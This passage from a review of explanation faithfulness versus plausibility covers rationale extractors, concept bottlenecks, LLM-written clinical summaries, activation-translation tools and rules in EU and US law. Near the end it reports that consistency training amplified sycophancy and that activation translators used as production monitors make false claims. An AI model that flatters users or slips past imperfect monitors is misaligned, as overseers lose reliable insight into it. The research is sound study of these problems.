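| People's own markings | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 | 93.8% |
| The words people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 | 20.5 | 93.5% |
| Random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 | 44.9 | 94.1% |

The trained extractors did well on both standards with almost no loss of accuracy. The faithfulness terms were necessary for this. An extractor trained only for plausibility had a comprehensiveness of 0.142 and a sufficiency of 0.255, barely better than Integrated Gradients applied to an ordinary model (0.119 and 0.258).

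The row for unmarked words is a reason for caution. Highlighting exactly the words that people had not marked gave about the same comprehensiveness as highlighting the words they had marked, though sufficiency was worse. Training can apparently raise comprehensiveness even for rather arbitrary highlights. Chan and colleagues also measured faithfulness with the same two quantities that the training had optimised. A test outside the loss, such as a planted shortcut, would have been stronger evidence.

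Across five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9% on a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. To calculate the score, results on each measure are rescaled so that the worst method compared gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then averaged. The score therefore ranks the methods but does not show how faithful any of them is.

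When the researchers gave the extractor a larger final stage, agreement with people's markings rose from 82.6 to 84.5, but sufficiency worsened from 0.113 to 0.154. They describe this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, although comprehensiveness hardly changed.

Five people also judged the highlights on 50 reviews. They rated how well the highlights fitted the model's prediction, giving the separate extractor's highlights 3.96 out of 5 and human markings 4.00, but they agreed only slightly with each other (kappa 0.16). When they guessed the model's prediction from the highlights, they were right 83.6% of the time with UNIREX and 41.2% with a competing method, A2R+P, which had scored well on overlap with human markings. A2R+P's predictions were often wrong, so people who followed its sensible highlights guessed an answer the model had not given.

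### REFER and the limits of joint training

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) kept the same loss but estimated how a small change in the word scores would alter the all-or-nothing selection. This let the task and faithfulness terms adjust the extractor too. The extractor could then move towards the words the model relied on, while the model moved towards the words people gave as reasons.

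In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the explanation terms changed the results on this dataset as follows.

| Measure | Without explanation terms | With explanation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with people's markings | 0.254 | 0.792 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| Sufficiency | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.3% |

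REFER's combined score beat the previous best by 11% on this dataset, but by only 3% on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained the CoS-E model with nine combinations of weights for the two standards and found that more plausible versions tended to be slightly less faithful. They concluded that their method could not improve the combination of the two beyond a certain level on CoS-E. They plot the relation but don't report its size, so it is weak evidence of a general conflict.

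REFER's highlights also remained fairly plausible when its predictions were wrong, with a token F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 when they were right. Sufficiency worsened from 0.049 for right predictions to 0.157 for wrong ones, meaning that the highlighted words alone reproduced the model's output less closely. A reader deciding whether to accept a prediction would therefore get little warning of an error from how the highlights look.

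Better explanations also did not stop the model from relying on shortcuts. HANS is a set of sentence pairs used to detect when models rely on crude cues, such as whether two sentences share the same words. Adding the explanation terms improved sufficiency on HANS from 0.305 to 0.071, but accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini had hoped that training on human highlights would help models generalise. A model can evidently use the words people chose and still combine them in a way that people would reject.

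### The cost in accuracy

Teaching a model to use the evidence people prefer may make it less accurate if other evidence predicts the label better. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured this cost. They added a term to the loss that rewards a classifier for responding more strongly to the words people marked than to random words from the same text:

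L = w₁·L_task + w₂·L_rationale, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Raising the weight w₂ favours plausibility. The researchers varied the weights to produce a range of models for each task, then picked one that seemed a good compromise. They used LIME to generate the explanations, and training did not change LIME itself.

| Classifier | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in agreement with people's markings (points) |
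|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Hate speech | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| BERT-Mini | Hate speech | −0.84 | +2.46 |
| Word-frequency model | Hate speech | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Word-frequency model | Film reviews | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| DistilBERT | Sentiment of tweets | +0.09 | +1.32 |

Accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but the gains were small too, and the one large gain came with a drop in accuracy of more than nine points. The researchers chose the compromise models by eye from results on the test data, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Sufficiency generally improved, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly.

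Resck and colleagues respond to Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection to pursuing plausibility. They agree that it would be wrong to train an explanation method to convince people. Their training changes how the classifier decides without changing the explanation method, so a more plausible explanation should reflect a more sensible decision. This defence holds only to the extent that LIME's explanations are faithful, which the researchers assume in their derivation and support with erasure tests.

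### Models that people can read

Rudin's 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. It argues that a separate explanation cannot match the model for every input, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a judge or doctor cannot tell which ones.

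She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. In her experience, simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful facts, such as a patient's age and test results. One of her examples is a list of three rules that uses a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether they will be rearrested. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

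A judge could read the whole of Rudin's rule list and see that it uses sex. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the score was opaque, so the judge had to trust an explanation that might have hidden the use of a postcode. But people may still find a readable model implausible. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment strongly objected to using gender, so many would probably have rejected Rudin's rules. The list meets the standard of faithfulness and lets readers dispute its plausibility.

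The pneumonia classifier could likewise be a scoring sheet:

score = 3·(portable) + 2·(crackles) + 2·(fever) + 1·(cough)

A clinician could see the three points for "portable" and ask the developers to remove them. The sheet shows the exact calculation, but not necessarily what the numbers mean. A feature can get points because it corrects for another feature rather than because it is a sign of disease, as with the suppressor variables that Haufe and colleagues describe.

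Readability is harder to achieve for images, because a formula with a weight for each pixel of an X-ray would be simple in form but useless to a radiologist.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, combine a network with a readable final step. The network g first turns an image x into scores for concepts that experts use, such as "cloudy area in the lung" or "enlarged heart". A simple formula f then turns the concept scores into a diagnosis:

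c = g(x), ŷ = f(c)

A radiologist who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. The model needs training images labelled with the concepts, although later versions add the concept layer to a network that has already been trained.

The bottleneck guarantees that the diagnosis depends only on the concept scores, but a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this extra information leakage.

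Suppose a network learns to give "cloudy area" a score of 0.93 on bedside films and 0.87 on other films that show the same cloudiness. To a radiologist, both scores mean that the lung is cloudy. The final formula could be

log-odds of pneumonia = 40 × (cloudiness − 0.90)

The probability is 77% for the bedside film and 23% for the other. The stated reason is "cloudy area" for both films, but the shortcut determines the diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same weakness in systems whose selector could encode the answer in the positions of the words it picked.

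Training the network only on the concept labels, and not on the diagnosis, avoids rewarding it for encoding the shortcut. The scores might still differ between bedside and other films, because a network can be more confident about one kind of image.

Developers can check for leakage by rounding each concept score to yes or no and seeing whether accuracy drops. Rounding would expose the leakage in the example above, since both films would get the same diagnosis. Developers can also train another network to predict from the scores whether a film came from the bedside, using only films that radiologists labelled identically. A third method is to alter the film, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, and check whether a concept score changes when the concept itself has not.

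Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to assume that a readable model is faithful therefore applies here too. Inspecting a scoring sheet's formula shows what the model computed from its inputs, while inspecting a concept bottleneck shows only the last step of the computation.

### Turning attributions into prose and checking the claims

Developers who cannot replace an opaque model can compute feature attributions and have a language model put them into words. The prose is easier to read than a table of scores, but it can misstate the scores. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested how well checks for such errors work.

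The model in Kamalov's study predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It can use brain scans, spinal fluid, genetic data and memory tests, but clinics often lack some of these. Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records, hid some of their results, and had the model make and explain its predictions without them. Restoring the hidden results then showed what difference they would have made.

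The attributions were already misleading before any language model saw them. To make a prediction, the model has to put something in place of a missing result, such as the average value, and the attribution method gives this substitute credit. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures it as

phantom share = Σ|φₖ| over the missing tests / Σ|φₖ| over all tests

If memory tests have a score of 0.20, an MRI scan 0.12 and a missing amyloid scan 0.08, the phantom share, meaning the share of the total score given to missing results, is 0.08/0.40, or 20%. Across five ways of handling missing data, this share averaged 12% to 23%. With four kinds of result missing, it reached 28% to 45%. One method showed no phantom attribution only because it replaced missing results with the same average used as the reference value. With a different reference, its share was 18%.

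Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family then wrote a total of 51,200 summaries for a physician. Some prompts contained only the attributions and the available results, while others listed the missing tests or included a template. In the strictest version, a program split each summary into claims, checked them and sent failures back for up to three revisions.

| Instructions to the writing model | Missing tests named as missing, open models | Correct about whether a missing test would matter, open models | Same, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Correct about the direction of an effect, open models |
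|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions only | 48% | 39% | 17% | 87% |
| Missing tests named in the prompt | 88% | 27% | 6% | 88% |
| Template | 85% | 41% | 82% | 86% |
| Template and claim checks | 84% | 69% | 99.9% | 88% |

Claim checks greatly improved statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction. Without them, the language models had to guess. The open models guessed that the prediction would change in 71% of these statements, but restoring the missing result changed it noticeably in only 26% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 guessed that it would not change in 76% of its statements, and the actual rate of change was 17%.

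The 99.9% figure would be hard to reproduce in a clinic because the checking program had access to the hidden results. It identified wrong statements for the language model to correct, and the study then scored the corrected statements against the same results. No such results exist for a patient who has never had the scan. Kamalov suggests that a developer could run the prediction model with several possible scan results and report how much the prediction changes, but this would describe a range of possibilities, not the patient's own result.

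Checking did not help with the direction of an effect, such as whether a memory score raised or lowered the predicted risk. The program mostly failed to recognise these claims in ordinary prose. In a sample of summaries, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. A physician confirmed that 27 of 50 summaries from the open models contained at least one wrong direction or false fact about the patient. The program had flagged none of them. Summaries written with claim checks contained fewer such errors, but only because they were shorter.

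Using a better model to write the summaries made more difference. With the template, the smallest open model got the direction right 74% of the time and the largest 92%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made two errors in 4,228 direction claims across all four sets of instructions. The judges were also Claude models, and Kamalov calibrated them on only 24 summaries. One of the judges had drafted the reference annotations for those summaries, and a physician had confirmed them.

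Asking for honesty about missing data sometimes led the open models to report a test as missing when it was not. This happened most often when the record was complete and the prompt told them to name missing tests. A template with a field they could fill with "none" eliminated the error.

Kamalov also found that phantom attribution carried over into the prose. The study reports that each unit of phantom share doubled the odds that a claim cited a missing test as evidence. One unit is the whole range from 0% to 100%, so a rise of ten percentage points would increase the odds by only about 7%.

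The study did not collect the ratings it had planned to test whether physicians find the checked summaries more convincing, so that question remains open. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), eight people rated explanations of hate speech classifications. They rated the language model's explanations 0.17 points more faithful on a five-point scale when the model had been given SHAP scores. Their trust was almost as high for wrong classifications as for right ones. The thesis concludes that participants could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but it defined faithfulness as overlap with words that people had marked, which measures plausibility.

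### Clinicians' verdicts on explanations built from concepts

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* presents a method that breaks the internal activity of a trained intensive care model into recurring patterns, each covering a few variables over several hours rather than a single measurement. A language model labels each pattern, for example as "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury) for rising creatinine and urea. Another component selects the patterns that matter most to the prediction for a patient, and a language model turns them into a paragraph.

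The selected patterns scored higher on comprehensiveness than the other explanation methods for four of the five prediction models. For the fifth, they scored 0.016, while the best alternative scored 0.071. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 labels for clinical plausibility, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5.

The same clinicians, all specialists with at least ten years' experience, compared paragraphs based on the patterns with paragraphs based on Integrated Gradients for 50 patients. By majority vote, they preferred the pattern-based paragraphs for reasoning in clinical concepts in 39 cases and the Integrated Gradients paragraphs in 4, with 7 ties. The vote on usefulness in deciding what to do next also favored the patterns, 23 to 9 with 18 ties. The vote on faithfulness was 4 to 4 with 42 ties, although individual clinicians judged it very differently.

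| Clinician | Patterns more faithful | Integrated Gradients more faithful | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 2 | 21 | 29 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 41 |

Clinician 1 saw no difference in 45 of the 50 pairs, and clinician 2 saw a difference in all of them. Agreement on faithfulness was slightly below chance (kappa −0.06). The study attributes this partly to different thresholds for calling a tie.

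Another limitation is that the clinicians compared each paragraph only with the analysis behind it. They judged whether it described that analysis accurately, not whether it was faithful to the prediction model. The language model could therefore get a perfect score by correctly describing patterns or attributions that misrepresented the prediction model.

Much of the advantage in plausibility came from the labels. Without them, the patterns beat Integrated Gradients on clinical concepts by only 24 to 23, with a language model as judge. When a language model first grouped the Integrated Gradients scores into its own concepts, the resulting paragraphs won 39 to 11. The researchers warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any source, so fluency is poor evidence that the underlying method is good.

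### Training for consistency between explanation and behaviour

Language models that explain their own answers offer another option, which is to train the explanation and the behaviour to agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary training cannot do this because it scores each answer separately. They propose an additional term that scores related answers together:

maximise L(θ) + λ·E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

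Here L(θ) is the usual training objective for a model with parameters θ. The function φ is 0 if the answers y₁ and y₂ to the inputs x₁ and x₂ are consistent and −1 if they are not, and λ sets the weight of consistency.

Suppose a language model diagnoses pneumonia from the invented note and cites the fever and crackles as its reasons. This explanation implies that deleting "portable" should not change the diagnosis. If the deletion reverses the diagnosis, φ is −1. Training can remove the contradiction by making the explanation mention "portable" or by making the diagnosis no longer depend on the word. Pres and colleagues treat these as separate goals. Changing the explanation makes it more faithful but less plausible to a doctor, while changing the diagnosis can satisfy both standards.

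A model could also avoid contradictions by being vague. "I considered the whole clinical picture" is compatible with any answer the model gives for the note without "portable". Hase and Potts address this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which turns forward simulation into a training method. A second model reads the original question, reasoning and answer, then tries to predict the first model's answer to an altered question. Training favours reasoning that helps the second model predict correctly, which vague reasoning would not do.

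A model can still succeed at this task without self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from a different family of models improved such predictions about nine-tenths as much as the model's own explanations did, so a model might get most of the reward by explaining how models in general tend to answer. The training also covers only the alterations the researchers thought of. A model trained to mention the influence of a user's opinion might still omit the influence of a word like "portable".

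Consistency training can also make a model's faults worse. A model that always agrees with its user, and admits that it does, would be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for testing.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used measurements of a network's internals as the correct answers in training, whereas consistency training uses behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe, among other things, which inputs activate particular features inside it. The trained model outperformed every baseline, and fine-tuned versions of a model explained that model better than other models did. This fits the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations. The researchers suggest that the advantage depends on how similar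 the explaining model's internal activity is to that of the model it explains.

### Translating internal activity into text

Some researchers bypass the model's own account and train a separate language model to describe its activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes while processing a text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes two approaches. An activation oracle receives an activation and answers questions about it. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

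h → z → ĥ

Training rewards a close match between ĥ and h, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but the objective doesn't directly reward it for being true or readable. In tests on three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions were readable and informative. They also contained verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. A false detail may persist because it helps the second model rebuild the activation. For instance, "the patient has chest pain" might produce roughly the right activation for a note about a cough.

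The translator may also just reproduce the text near the activation, an objection that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses. If so, a description of the pneumonia note that mentions a portable film would show that the note mentioned one, which the doctor already knew.

Researchers can test this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. If several models with different secrets process the same prompt, only their internal activity differs. A translation that names the right secret for each model cannot have come from the prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that activation oracles have recovered secrets of this kind that appeared nowhere in the conversation. But in those tests, researchers asked the oracle a question designed for the task, with a known answer. A doctor or auditor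 may not know what to ask. The paper also argues that an explanation can draw on the translator's own processing instead of that of the model under study.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make invented details easier to catch. The method first reconstructs the source text from an activation. A separate model, with no further training, then answers questions using only the reconstruction, so a person can read the reconstruction and see where an answer came from. However, information can be present in an activation without affecting the output. To find out whether the pneumonia model used the word "portable", researchers would still have to change the word or the activation and measure the effect.

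In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some false descriptions are acceptable in a monitor if people investigate the cases it flags. A doctor who reads a single translation about one patient has no such check unless the hospital provides it.

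## What rules in medicine, credit and the courts require

A rule can require that readers understand an explanation, that it convinces them, or that it accurately describes how the system reached its output. The main rules in medicine, credit and the courts differ in how strictly they require understanding and accuracy, but none requires an explanation to convince anyone.

### NIST's four principles

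The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, treats understanding and truth as separate requirements. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out four principles for systems that are supposed to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers can understand the explanation.
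- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even an absurd reason would satisfy it. The third, explanation accuracy, is close to faithfulness. NIST added it because a clear but false explanation would satisfy the first two. The second, "Meaningful", demands less than plausibility does, because a doctor can understand that a classifier relied on the word "portable" and still think that is a bad reason.

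Phillips and colleagues let accuracy vary with the audience, since a short explanation for the public must omit details a specialist would need. They don't say how much an explanation can omit before it stops being accurate. They warn that an inaccurate explanation of a reoffending prediction could cause a miscarriage of justice, the same danger Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

The principles are voluntary, so nobody enforces them and ignoring them breaks no law.

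### An invented loan refusal

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant the reason was "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The bank's model adds up points and approves any application that scores at least 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum points | Average for applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 33 | 32 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 40 | 34 |
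| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 27 |
| Time of application | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 123 | 102 |

The applicant filled in the form at two in the morning. In the bank's records, people who applied at night repaid less often, so the model gives them no points for the time of application. The same form sent at two in the afternoon would have earned 10 more points and passed with 105. Even the highest income would have raised the total only to 98.

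The letter gives low income as the reason, which a loan officer would find sensible, but a higher income would not have changed the decision. Under NIST's principles, the letter's explanation is meaningful but inaccurate.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

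The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, but the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

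The CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the one it had reported, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the actual one. The explanation must therefore be faithful, at least about the main procedure and principles.

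The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the right by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also can't use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain it.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. Phillips and colleagues note that such "what if" explanations need not reveal a system's inner workings, so they can protect a company's intellectual property. But a company can choose which changes to mention. The bank could truthfully tell the loan applicant that it would have approved the loan for them without any debts, since the 5 extra points would have brought the total to 100. If it said only this, the applicant would still not know that the bank had used the time of application.

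#### Who checks whether the explanation is true?

The Austrian court had asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet needed to disclose. The expert's list included the formula, the value the customer received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the customer could check the explanation. The court feared that companies could give false information if customers had no way to check it.

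The CJEU did not adopt this list. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. National law cannot impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. The court relied here on the advisory opinion in the case, *Opinion of Advocate General* (Richard de la Tour, 2024).

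Authorities and courts can therefore compare an explanation with the system, but they are most likely to do so after someone complains. The Austrian customer had reason to be suspicious because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. The loan applicant has no such clue, since people expect banks to refuse loans when income is too low. In this respect, a false explanation is safer for the company when it is plausible.

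A company breaches the GDPR if it refuses to explain a decision or describes a procedure it did not apply. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights under the regulation.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, organisations that use such a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must give them clear, correct instructions that describe, where relevant, what the system can provide to help explain its output.

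Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it when necessary. A heat map that convinced doctors but led them to misread the output would work against this purpose. The article does not prescribe a test of faithfulness, so developers and authorities still have to decide what evidence is sufficient.

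If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions in which a human took part, which often fall outside the GDPR right. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

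A bank could hardly claim to have explained the main elements of the loan decision if it had left out the time of application, even though Article 86 does not use the words "actually applied". The same would be true even if a loan officer had approved the model's refusal without looking further.

National market surveillance authorities check compliance with the Act, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses the Act lists separately, such as credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it may have little practical effect until those duties start.

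### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is more explicit about false reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application did not meet internal standards.

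According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender cannot leave out any principal reason. This applies even if the applicant may not see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example of a car's age. The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, so the bank would have to name the time of application even if it looked odd as a reason.

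The rule does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "time of application" would be an acceptable reason. An applicant might not realise from those three words that applying in the afternoon would have been enough to get approved.

The same application can therefore produce different verdicts on the bank's letter in the EU and the US.

| What the bank tells the applicant | EU data protection law | US credit law |
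|---|---|---|
| "Your income was too low for this loan" | Breach: not the procedure actually applied | Breach: omits the principal reason |
| "Your score was too low" | Breach: doesn't say which data the bank used | Breach: not specific |
| "With no debts, you would have been approved" | Probably a breach: true, but omits the time of application | Breach: omits the principal reason |
| "You applied at 2 a.m." | Enough only if the bank also explains how it used the other data | Complies |

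Regulators enforce the US duty, and applicants can sue for damages. Regulation B excuses unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical errors if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A bank that regularly picked the most sensible-looking reason from a list would struggle to use this defence.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying that their model was too complicated to understand. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for some models. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if it was not the actual reason. The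 invented bank made this mistake when it gave the reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which comes from the sample form.

The circulars explain the CFPB's reading of the law, but the duty comes from the act and Regulation B. Withdrawing them would remove some guidance but would not allow lenders to give false reasons.

### Can lenders show that a reason is accurate?

The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed. The loan applicant was 9 points below that average for time of application and 2 points below it for income, so time of application ranks first among the reasons.

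Another accepted method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. Suppose that average is 8 points for time of application and 39 for payment history. The applicant is then 8 points below average on time of application and 9 below on payment history, so payment history comes first. Both rankings are correct, but they use different benchmarks. The bank would be wise to report both factors, because it cannot omit a principal reason.

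With a neural network, the bank has no table of points. It could use SHAP, but those scores also depend on the comparison group and are subject to the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. A more direct test is to change only the time of application and run the model again, although other inputs that carry the same information can hide the effect.

These difficulties affect borderline cases more than obvious ones. Reasonable methods might disagree about whether debts or payment history mattered more, but a simple test would have shown that no increase in income would have got this application approved. A lender can therefore catch some false reasons without fully explaining its model. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B sets a numerical threshold for faithfulness, so it is unclear how a court would treat a method that gave most applicants a correct explanation but gave a wrong one to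 the applicant who sued.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule about whether doctors can check the basis of a recommendation themselves. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the agency's current reading of the law.

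Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the four criteria that software must meet to qualify for the exclusion:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not direct their decision.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

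The last criterion comes closest to a duty to explain. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and the medical information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and clinical study results. The output should include relevant patient information and what is unknown. The FDA advises developers to show the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader.

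These recommendations mainly cover what a doctor needs in order to understand and question the advice. They don't include a test of whether the reasons on the screen match the model's process. The "basis for the recommendation" could mean the medical evidence, such as a guideline and the patient's symptoms, which a doctor can evaluate without knowing how the software works. It could also mean the factors that led the software to its recommendation. If the pneumonia classifier shows "fever, crackles" but relies on "portable", a doctor can review the displayed evidence but not what led the classifier to 0.90.

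The second criterion might catch this shortcut, because the FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Such sources support crackles as a sign of pneumonia, but they hardly support using the place where staff took the X-ray. A developer who listed the input only as "clinical note" could still easily miss the problem.

#### When explanations are not enough

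An explanation can't satisfy the last criterion if the doctor has no time to consider it. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software, but a version that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours fails the criterion and remains subject to the agency's oversight. The same is true of software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, though not of comparable software for chronic back pain.

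The FDA's reason is that over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, gets worse when people have to act quickly. In the experiments with doctors and medical students, explanations sometimes made participants more likely to agree with wrong advice even when there was no emergency. So a developer may give doctors everything the FDA recommends without making them any more independent of the software.

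The exclusion doesn't apply to networks that read chest X-rays, because they analyse images. These networks count as medical devices, however clear their heat maps are.

Software that fails the test is a device and has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, unless the agency has chosen not to enforce them for software of that kind. A company commits a breach if it sells software as exempt when it is not, but not merely because its software fails the test. The company first judges whether its software is exempt, and the FDA can disagree and take action.

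### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

US federal courts consider whether AI evidence is reliable, which is related to whether someone can explain it. If an expert witness uses an AI tool to reach an opinion, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side presenting the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. The trial judge checks this before the jury hears the evidence and usually excludes the evidence if not satisfied.

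The evidence rules leave a gap when no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program by pressing a button and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover this witness. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces an accurate result, but the standard of proof for authenticity is much lower than for reliability.

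Rule 901(b)(9) causes confusion because it refers to accuracy in a rule about authenticity. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an October 2025 memo to the committee discussed this problem but cautioned that abolishing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

#### The proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to address the gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to AI evidence presented without an expert. Under the committee's May 2026 revision, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

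Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, if nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But the party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Judge Richard Sullivan had said earlier that a system might be reliable even if no witness could explain how it learns, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

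The draft therefore accepts validation in place of an explanation, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend in medicine. An account of how developers trained a facial recognition system does not explain why it matched a particular defendant's face. If the system is right 99% of the time in relevant tests, a judge might admit the match without a faithful explanation of it. The defendant would then have little basis for arguing that this match was one of the errors.

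In its draft note, the committee suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, since lawyers can cross-examine a human expert but not a program. It also asks judges to consider whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why the process works. This information would help a defence lawyer test a plausible explanation as well as the result.

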